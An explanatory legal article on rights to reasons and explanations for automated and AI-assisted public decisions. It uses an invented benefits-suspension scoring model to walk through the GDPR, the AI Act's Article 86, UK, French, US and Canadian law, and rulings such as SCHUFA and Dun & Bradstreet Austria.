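# Explaining automated state decisions: legal rights to reasons and the limits of post-hoc explanation

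## Reasons, explanations and automated state decisions

Public authorities use computer models when deciding whether to stop a person's benefit, whom to hire or dismiss, and whether to release a defendant before trial. A decision is solely automated if the model's output takes effect without meaningful human involvement, and AI-assisted if an official sees the model's score, classification or draft and then decides. In both cases, the person the authority decides about (the affected person) may ask why. The central question about explaining such decisions is whether anyone can give an answer that the affected person can use.

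Automated state decisions are already common. According to *The Inscrutable Code* (2025), the UK government has used at least fifty-five automated systems, many of which outsiders do not understand well. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales mentioned a Home Office tool that gave visa applications a risk rating and an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to pick benefit claims to investigate. Explanations were often thin even before automation. In the United States, refused claimants often get only a form letter, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Some affected people now have a legal right to reasons or an explanation, and authorities have to work out what to tell them.

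### From features to a decision

Take an invented benefits office that wants to find claimants with undeclared income. Its model uses two features, a feature being a recorded fact about a person. L is 1 if the claimant reported income late and 0 if not. M is 1 if the claimant recently moved house and 0 if not. From these the model computes a score, which is an estimate of the probability that the claimant has undeclared income:

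f = 0.10 + 0.15L + 0.10M + 0.30LM

The office suspends payments when the score reaches a threshold of 0.50. Two yes-or-no features allow only four kinds of claimant.

| Late report (L) | Recent move (M) | Score | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | continue |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | continue |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | continue |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | suspended |

The claimant in this example reported late and recently moved, so the score is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.65 and the payments stop. Neither fact alone would stop them, because the last term, 0.30LM, counts only when both are present. That term makes up almost half of the score. Without it, the score would be 0.35 and the payments would continue.

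Staff at the office chose the 0.50 threshold, which the formula does not determine. At a threshold of 0.70, the same claimant would keep the money. The score also does not establish the claimant's actual income. If the estimates are accurate, about 35 of every 100 claimants with both facts on file have declared everything, and the office suspends their payments too.

An office could reach the same four outcomes with written rules. Someone writes "suspend if the report was late and the claimant has moved", and a program applies it. Sales counts this kind of computerised decision tree as a simple form of automated decision-making. A claimant's lawyer can ask the person who chose each branch why they chose it.

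With a learned model, a program sets the numbers by fitting them to past cases. The 0.30 added for a late report together with a move reflects how often that combination went with undeclared income in the office's old files, whatever their quality. Nobody at the office chose that figure. Sales contrasts older statistical methods, in which people select the variables and can identify the weight of each, with learning algorithms that find their own patterns and attach no explanatory weight to particular variables.

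A language model is also a learned model, but it is trained to predict text and its output is prose. An official might use one to summarise the claimant's file, grade the claim or draft the suspension letter. The draft may look exactly like a set of reasons even if it is unconnected to how the office reached the outcome. Pasquale (2025) refers to this difficulty in the title *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*.

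The benefits formula is far simpler than most models that authorities buy. A real model may have hundreds of features and no formula a person could read. With only twenty yes-or-no features, the table above would need more than a million rows.

### Why a system may be hard to read

Sales distinguishes three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies. One is secrecy, where a supplier conceals how a system works to protect its intellectual property. A court can order disclosure, if necessary only to a restricted group of people, as English courts do in competition and intellectual property cases.

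Lack of expertise is a different obstacle. Even if the code is open to inspection, neither the claimant nor the judge can read it. An expert witness can help. Sales expects that judges will have to admit more expert evidence in judicial review, the procedure in which English courts examine whether a public body acted lawfully, and perhaps allow cross-examination of experts, which is rare in that procedure. Expert evidence and cross-examination both take time and money that a person without benefits does not have.

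Some systems are so complex that even experienced engineers cannot follow how they produce an output, and more disclosure does not fix this. *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025), published on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, lists among the unsettled questions whether a model's source code and training data can satisfy a duty to give reasons. A claimant given the formula and threshold for the two-feature model could at least check the arithmetic, but the same disclosure for a model with hundreds of features would be long and would not explain the decision.

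Authorities with such models therefore turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. Such an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, but it can be fluent and plausible without being faithful.

### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

Suppose the office accurately tells the claimant in a letter that the score was 0.65, that the late report and the recent move together produced it, and that suspension starts at 0.50. The letter explains how the output arose, but not which legal power allows the office to suspend payments or which fact about the claimant's income meets the conditions of that power. Neither a late report nor a change of address is undeclared income. The letter lacks reasons, which are the legal and factual grounds that an authority offers to justify a decision.

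Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, draws on earlier work in English law to distinguish how a decision came about from why it is acceptable. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, draws the same distinction using an older pair of terms from the philosophy of science, the context of discovery and the context of justification. Writing about credit scoring, Górski concludes that a right to explanation has to include a legal justification, because a technical account alone leaves the consumer with nothing to act on.

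*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) distinguishes explanation from justification less sharply. It treats an explanation as the part of a justification that identifies the main factors behind a decision. The justification must also show why the decision was right and just. This fits the benefits case fairly well, because an office can hardly defend a suspension without knowing what led to it.

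Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, asked what people usually want when the law requires a person to explain a decision. They held that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. They concluded that AI systems can generally meet this standard, though doing so sometimes takes considerable resources, and that for now the law should hold them to roughly the same standard as people.

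The two-feature model easily meets this test. The factors were the late report and the move, and payments would have continued if either had been absent. A neighbour who reported late but had not moved scored 0.25. The claimant still cannot tell from these answers whether the suspension was lawful, so the three questions are a good test of an explanation but an incomplete test of reasons.

"Justification" has another use in this literature that is easily confused with reasons. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word for the defence of using a model at all, for everyone it affects. That defence rests on the model's track record, its fairness across groups and whether the quantity it predicts is the one that matters. Experts produce this evidence, and the public can at most be assured that it exists. The office might have excellent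 evidence of this kind and still have made no finding about this claimant's income.

Lawyers also distinguish the adequacy of reasons from the correctness of the decision. According to UKSCBlog's *New Judgment*, the UK Supreme Court held in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent*, a 2017 planning case, that adequate reasons leave no room for genuine doubt about what the authority decided and why. A decision can meet that standard and still be wrong. In EU law, Brandes notes, a missing or inadequate statement of reasons is a procedural defect, separate from the question of whether the decision is lawful in substance.

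American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not supply new ones. English judges similarly resist what they call post hoc rationalisation. Sales would extend their caution to automated systems, but acknowledges that courts may have to accept later reasons more readily where a system cannot produce them when it makes the decision.

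The phrase "post hoc" can mislead here because it covers two kinds of explanation. A faithful post-hoc explanation of the 0.65 score describes something that was already true when the payments stopped, so it resembles permissible elaboration, provided that the office acted on the score. Courts distrust explanations that somebody fits to the outcome afterwards. The claimant cannot tell from the letter alone which kind it contains.

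Officials can also give reasons that are clear and timely but untrue. The US Commerce Secretary cited the enforcement of voting rights law as his reason for wanting a citizenship question on the census. According to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that this could not adequately explain the decision, because the Secretary had set out to reinstate the question before anyone raised voting rights. The Court held that agencies must offer "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can scrutinise.

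### What reasons are for

The most basic purpose of giving reasons is to help the affected person understand the decision so that they can challenge it. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) gives this as the function of the duty to state legal and factual grounds. According to *Reason-Giving in Administrative Law*, scholars of English administrative law add that reasons communicate respect, focus the official's mind and help courts review the decision.

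Mr Justice Sedley gave a much-quoted list of the benefits of giving reasons in *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993). Giving reasons may concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions, show the recipient that this has happened, and show how the decision-maker reached the result. Alternatively, it may "alert the recipient to a justiciable flaw in the process", meaning one on which a court can act. In a passage quoted by the New Law Journal, Sedley also warned that a duty to give reasons may burden decision-makers unduly and force a group to feign unanimity. Doshi-Velez and colleagues make a more general point about the burden of explanation. Explaining every diagnosis to a colleague might reduce a doctor's mistakes, but it would certainly leave time for fewer patients.

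English law has no general duty to give reasons, although statutes often impose one and fairness sometimes demands it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats this as a useful precedent. Judges have long dealt with the opacity of human decision-makers by examining whether the official followed the right procedure and considered the right things. People cannot reliably report their own motives, so requiring perfect insight into a model would set a standard that no official meets. But this kind of review requires evidence of how the decision was made, and an official who relied on a score they could not interpret may be unable to show that only relevant facts went into it.

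Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that explanations of AI outputs can serve as reasons. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: better and more just decisions, due process, respect for the agency of both parties, and the authority of the decision-maker. They argue that the first three depend largely on how giving reasons affects a human decision-maker. Someone who expects to defend a decision takes more care over it and worries about colleagues and appeals, but these pressures don't affect a model. An explanation can still make the affected person more willing to accept the outcome, and the researchers regard that as a danger because an inaccurate explanation may do it just as well.

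The argument fits solely automated decisions best. An official who has to sign the suspension letter and write grounds for it still feels the pressure. The people who chose the features and the threshold might feel it too, if they knew somebody would ask them to defend those choices.

### Contestability and recourse

A person who has lost a benefit may want two things from an explanation. One is contestability, the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. The other is recourse, the ability to change one's circumstances and get a better decision in future.

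If a clerk logged the claimant's income report as late when it had arrived on time, correcting L to 0 gives a score of 0.20, and the claimant has a good case for getting the payments back. If the report really was late, the claimant can stay below the threshold by reporting on time from now on, but that won't recover the money already withheld.

Huang and Grote show that seeking recourse and contesting a decision rest on opposite assumptions. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the system as it is and wants guidance on how to satisfy it, so the relationship is cooperative. Someone who contests a decision suspects an error that the authority may prefer not to reveal. Recourse depends on things a person can change, whereas a challenge often involves things they cannot easily change, such as race or age. The claimant cannot undo the house move, but can argue that it has no proper bearing on whether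 somebody declared their income.

Huang and Grote require the claimant to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review even if it would not be enough to overturn the decision. The claimant may be able to show this without any information from the model. For example, bank statements that show no undeclared income would be enough, even if L and M were both correct and the arithmetic had no mistakes.

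Huang and Grote analyze only fully automated decisions and set aside AI-assisted ones, which they consider harder. An official can misuse a sound score or correct for a bad one. If an official at the benefits office looked at the 0.65 before stopping the payments, the claimant also needs to know how that official interpreted it, which the formula does not show.

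## Which decisions carry a right to an explanation

When an authority stops a claimant's payments, the claimant's legal rights depend partly on what role an official played in the decision. Some laws require an explanation only for solely automated decisions, others also cover AI-assisted decisions, and the older duties to give reasons apply whether or not the authority used a computer. An authority that receives a request can work out what explanation it must give by answering four questions in order.

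To work out whether a claimant has a right to an explanation, an authority first has to identify the decision. When a benefits office suspends payments because of a score, the decision is the suspension, not the score, but the distinction is less clear if one body calculates the score and another acts on it. The authority then has to establish whether an official with the power to reach a different result considered the case, or whether payments stopped automatically once the score passed a threshold such as 0.50. It also has to judge how serious the effect is. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities finalised in 2018 list the denial of a statutory benefit as a legal effect and treat the denial of a job opportunity as comparably serious. A score that only selects a claimant for a routine check, while payments continue, is harder to classify. Finally, the authority has to determine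 which legal regime applies, which depends mostly on its country and on whether it is acting for policing purposes. Several regimes may cover the same decision, so a claimant who fails under one may succeed under another.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right extends to profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an authority can breach it even if nobody objects.

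The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Public authorities mostly need the last exception. For contracts and consent, Article 22 itself guarantees human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must itself provide suitable safeguards, so a benefits claimant has to look in that law to find them. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

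Article 22 does not mention explanations. Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but recitals only guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves. Article 15(1)(h), part of the right of access to one's data, is binding but worded differently. It entitles a person to know that automated decision-making is taking place and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing.

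Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision, and argued that Article 15(1)(h) required only the general explanation. They pointed out that the word "envisaged" in the article refers to the future, and that the legislators had left the explanation of individual decisions out of the binding articles.

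Selbst and Powles answered in the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also argued that, in practice, general information about a system often explains a particular decision. A claimant who has the benefits formula, for instance, can work out why the payments stopped. The Court of Justice settled the main point in 2025, when it ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the explanation must cover how the system had actually used the person's own data.

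Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22. A person could argue from this wording that the requirement also covers some AI-assisted decisions outside Article 22, but it does not clearly oblige an authority to provide the information for them.

### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice decided part of the question of how much human involvement takes a case outside Article 22. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued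 that it made no decisions, because the bank had refused the loan.

The Court disagreed, holding in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan if the score is too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, the applicant could ask the bank for the logic behind the score, but the bank did not have it. SCHUFA did, but would have had no duty to disclose it.

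Suppose an official at the benefits office reviews 1,000 claimants whose scores passed the threshold and suspends 990 of them. After *SCHUFA*, the office cannot safely call these decisions AI-assisted just because an official signed each one. The high agreement rate is evidence that the official relied on the score, but not proof. If the official compared the bank statements with the declared income in every file and found undeclared income 990 times, the suspensions were based on the statements. They were based on the score if the official had two minutes for each file and nothing else to look at. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so an office that wants to point to its officials' involvement needs records of what they examined and the cases where they departed from the score.

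*SCHUFA* concerned two organisations, and the gap in legal protection that troubled the Court is smaller when one office both calculates the score and acts on it. That office's decision can still count as solely automated, however. Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and does more than make a token gesture. An official who approves every suspension by habit would fail that test.

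If the office fails this test, it needs a law that authorises the automation, and the claimant can ask for the logic behind the decision under Article 15(1)(h). Whoever controls the data has to answer. SCHUFA produced scores for its own purposes, so it had to provide the information itself. If a supplier only runs a model on the office's instructions, that duty would normally stay with the office.

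### AI-assisted decisions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers much of what Article 22 leaves out. Article 86 entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, which the Act defines as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, must provide these explanations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full article within the amended Act. The right applies only if several conditions are all met.

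The deployer must have based the decision on the system's output. The word "solely" does not appear, so an official who weighs the score against other evidence may still owe an explanation. An official who ignored the score would not owe one, but the Act does not define how much reliance is enough. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

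The system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III, which includes systems used in recruitment and staff management, education, access to public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Article 86 excludes the annex's second point, which covers safety components in critical infrastructure such as roads and water supply. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people.

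To count as an AI system under the Act, software must infer how to produce its outputs. The learned benefits model does that. A program that applies rules written by staff probably does not, in which case Article 86 would give the claimant no right to an explanation. The GDPR would still apply if no official was meaningfully involved in the decision.

EU or national law may restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86. The article also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person subject to a solely automated decision would usually start with the GDPR. Article 86 therefore matters most for AI-assisted decisions.

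### Whether Article 86 can be used now

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, made it hard to determine when Article 86 starts to apply. Under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for listed provisions, and Article 86 is not one of them. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu accordingly gives that date. But the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and Section 1 contains Article 6(2), the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk.

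A claimant could argue that Article 86 can apply without the postponed duties, because Annex III already identifies the systems and explaining a decision does not depend on those duties. An authority could answer that Article 86 covers nothing yet, because no Annex III system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies. The claimant's reading is reasonable, because the legislators could have postponed Article 86 and did not.

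Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It covers high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". The Act applies to operators of those systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a date also given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

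For Annex III systems, the cutoff is most naturally read as 2 December 2027, so every system in use today predates it. If the provision means what it appears to, a benefits office that does not change its model need not answer an Article 86 request until August 2030. The drafting leaves some room for argument because another section of Chapter III has applied since August 2025, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point. For now, a claimant probably cannot enforce Article 86 against a public authority.

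The claimant may not know to ask for an explanation. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but it is in Section 3, so it applies only from December 2027.

### The UK's safeguards since February 2026

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR, including an almost identical Article 22 (Fieldfisher, *Article 22*). The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Significant decisions that use sensitive data remain more tightly restricted.

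Article 22C applies to significant decisions that use personal data and are made without meaningful human involvement. The body responsible must give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The article does not use the word "explanation".

Much therefore depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the authority reached the decision through profiling. The benefits score is a form of profiling, so an official who rarely looked beyond it would have difficulty showing that their involvement was meaningful. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. *SCHUFA* was decided after Brexit and does not bind UK courts, but they may consider it.

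Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Article 22C does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result. UK data protection law has no equivalent of Article 86 covering these decisions. A claimant challenging one must rely on statutes and the common law, including officials' duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding.

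The same Act requires police and other law enforcement bodies to provide parallel safeguards, but only for decisions with adverse effects. They can withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services can avoid the rules more easily, because their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. If a human has that opportunity, the rules don't apply, even if the human never uses it.

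### Weaker access in policing

When police, prosecutors or prison authorities in the EU process data to deal with crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect the person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards that include the right to human intervention.

The Law Enforcement Directive's right of access is narrower than the GDPR's. Article 14 lets people see their data and learn the purposes, recipients and storage periods, but it does not require anything like the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved". National law may also restrict access to protect investigations. Recital 38 mentions an explanation of the decision, but recitals are not binding on their own, and Wachter and colleagues thought people were in roughly the same position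 under the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act could eventually close much of this gap, because it covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including several used in policing.

### General duties to give reasons

Administrative law can require reasons independently of data protection law. The EU's own institutions must give reasons for their decisions under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 41 does not address national authorities, but general principles of EU law require them to explain decisions that affect rights under EU law, so that the person affected can defend those rights in court. Other decisions fall under national law, which varies. Germany's administrative procedure act requires reasons for written decisions but exempts some issued with automatic equipment, if the circumstances do not call for reasons.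 French law goes further than the GDPR. An authority that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing must disclose this and, on request, communicate the main rules of the processing, even if an official took the decision. These duties are subject to exceptions that protect certain secrets.

Where no English statute requires reasons, a claimant has to argue that fairness requires them. In the *Institute of Dental Surgery* case, the court recognised a duty to give reasons where the interest at stake is highly regarded in law, such as personal liberty, or where the decision appears aberrant. Both grounds apply whether or not the decision was automated. A claimant could argue that a decision appears aberrant if a model suspended payments despite ample evidence on file that the income declaration was correct.

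In the United States, the right arises when government takes away something that the Constitution protects. The due process clauses bar government from depriving people of life, liberty or property without fair procedure, and a benefit that someone already receives by statutory right counts as property. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) required states to give notice detailing their reasons before ending welfare payments. *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) gave public employees who can be dismissed only for cause the right to an explanation of the employer's evidence and a chance to respond. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. People who have not yet received a benefit or a job have weaker protection, though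 federal agencies must usually give brief grounds when they deny a written request.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, binds most federal departments and covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers". A department first assesses a system's impact on a scale from I to IV. Under the original version, general explanations of common results were enough at level I. At level II, a person who was refused a benefit or service could request an explanation, and at levels III and IV the department had to supply one with the refusal. Because the directive includes systems that only assist officials, it covers AI-assisted decisions without any dispute about whether a human was meaningfully involved. But it is an internal government policy, so a person cannot rely on it in court as they could on a statute.

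### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. One would let a solely automated decision count as necessary for a contract under Article 22 even if a human could have taken it. This would matter more to public employers than to benefits offices, which usually rely on a statute.

A change to Article 12 could affect far more people, because that article governs how they exercise their right of access under Article 15. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. At present the motive does not matter. In 2023 the Court of Justice upheld a patient's right to a free copy of medical records that the patient wanted for a possible negligence claim. Under the proposal, a benefits office might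 argue that a claimant who requests the logic behind a suspension to challenge it is abusing the right. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

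National governments in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the plan's changes to Article 22 in a draft that emerged in March, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed this but warned that the draft still changed transparency duties and how people exercise their data rights. The Council's revised compromise, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), followed in May.

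The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* highlights AI training, cookies and the definition of personal data, which the Council would keep. The March draft suggests that the Council would leave Article 22 unchanged and accept some limits on access requests under Articles 12 and 15, but governments may have agreed on different terms by October. The agreed wording is in Council document ST 14756/26.

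None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. The Council and Parliament can begin negotiating only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Until the institutions adopt a text, authorities must answer requests under the existing GDPR.

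| Regime | What triggers it | Does it cover AI-assisted decisions? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effect | Not clearly, but a score that others rely on heavily can itself be the decision | In force; amendments under negotiation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | Yes | Formally applies; probably not yet enforceable against public authorities |
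| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Solely automated decision with adverse legal or significant effect | No | In force; no express right to the logic |
| EU duty to give reasons | Decision by an EU institution, or a national decision affecting EU rights | Yes | In force |
| English law | A statute, or fairness in the particular case | Yes | In force; no general duty |
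| US due process | Loss of a protected liberty or property interest | Yes | In force; content depends on a balance of interests |
| Canadian directive | Federal administrative decision that a system makes or supports | Yes | In force as government policy |

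## What the explanation must contain, and when information may be withheld

The statutes leave largely open what an authority's explanation must contain. Górski lists some possible meanings of the "logic" of a credit score: a notice that an AI system was involved, the data it received, the usual weight of each factor, the weights in one person's case, or the complete mathematics. A benefits office has the same options. The ruling that has narrowed them most came from a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

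### The ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22) concerned a customer, CK, who was refused a €10-a-month contract by an Austrian mobile operator. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the rating. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in October 2019 because CK had learned only a score and the fact that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to do so because it considered that the company had already met its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing more since the ruling.

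CK sued the city, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company should also supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The court had grounds for suspicion because the score the company had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had marked her as unable to pay €10 a month.

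The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much information makes an explanation "meaningful", and whether CK had to receive enough to contest the decision and check that the explanation was true. It also asked what should happen if the information included trade secrets or other people's data.

The Court of Justice based its answer to the first question mainly on the purpose of the right. People cannot contest a decision or put their side of the case if they do not understand the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. The company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in a form she could understand.

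Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, discussed below. The Court offered it as one possibility for this kind of profiling and did not say that it would always be enough. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how their data "have been used" as well as which data.

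A post-hoc explanation that misdescribes what the model did does not describe the procedure "actually applied", however clear it is. After this judgment, it is hard to maintain the older criticism, repeated in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), that data protection law gives weak guarantees because it does not require explanations to be faithful to the model.

The ruling gives CK only limited means of checking the company's explanation. The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It said that people can use a different part of Article 15 to check whether their data are correct, and that the company had to explain why the profiling contradicted the score it had shown her. But it gave her no right to the formula or the comparison scores. Claimants are entitled to a true explanation, but they will often need a regulator or a court to find out whether the one they were given is true.

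### What carries over to public authorities

Article 15(1)(h) applies to both public and private bodies. A benefits office that automatically suspends payments must explain how it arrived at a score of 0.65 from the late report and the move, and it cannot refuse because its model is too complicated.

The Court tied the explanation to the rights in Article 22(3), which fits public authorities less well because that provision does not cover decisions authorised by statute, as most of theirs are. An authority would still have only a weak argument that it owes less detail. Article 15(1)(h) makes no exception for such decisions, and the claimant has to know what to challenge, whatever procedure the statute provides.

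Article 23 gives governments a stronger option by allowing legislation to restrict the right of access for purposes that include preventing crime and protecting social security finances. A benefits office cannot create such a restriction through an internal policy. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of the right.

The Court had already considered opaque state systems in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which concerned the screening of airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. It ruled out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human review, partly because passengers might be unable to find out why the program had flagged them and would lose an effective remedy in court. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) interprets the case as requiring both global explanations,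 which describe how a system works in general, and local ones, which account for a single result. National courts had disagreed about which kind of explanation the GDPR requires. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required only the aggregate weights for all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, aggregate weights alone are unlikely to be enough, because the explanation has to concern the person's own data and a specific result.

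A benefits office needs a statutory power to stop a payment, whereas the phone operator needed none to turn CK away. An explanation that would have satisfied CK's rights is therefore only part of what the office must provide.

### The system's role and the decision's main elements

Article 86 of the AI Act requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. Unlike the GDPR wording, which is about what a machine did with personal data, Article 86 covers a procedure in which the machine may be one of several parts.

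An official might see the score of 0.65, read the claimant's bank statements and then suspend the payments. To explain the system's role, the office would have to say when the official saw the score, what the official understood it to mean, and whether the payments would have stopped without it. The formula doesn't contain this information, so the office has to get it from the official, preferably on the day of the decision.

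"Main elements" is less clear. It could require the office to name the features that contributed most to the score or, more broadly, to set out the main grounds for the suspension, including what the official found in the bank statements. The broader reading fits the text better because the article refers to the elements of the decision and mentions the system separately. The Court of Justice has not settled the question.

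The deployer of a system often did not build it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers supply each explanation method with a card that sets out the method's limitations, and suggests that deployers could use the card when they write to affected people. An office with such a card could at least avoid overstating what its explanation shows, though the card would not contain the official's reasons.

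### Rules that France and Italy made for the state

French law is more specific than either EU text. When someone asks a French authority for the main rules of its algorithmic processing, a 2017 decree requires it to supply the following in intelligible form:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
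- the operations it carried out

The first item anticipates Article 86 and the third requires a local explanation. The benefits office could comply on a single page.

In 2018, France's parliament widened the circumstances in which authorities may take individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, partly because self-learning algorithms might apply rules that the administration itself did not know. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the law but read strict conditions into it. The authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it processed their case. The Council therefore held that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision.

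The two-feature model would meet the Council's conditions. A program learned its numbers from old files, but they stay fixed until staff replace them. A model that retrained itself every night and went straight into use would not meet the conditions. A fixed model with hundreds of features is harder to judge. It does not revise its own rules, but the office might still be unable to explain in detail how the model processed one claimant's file, which the Council also requires.

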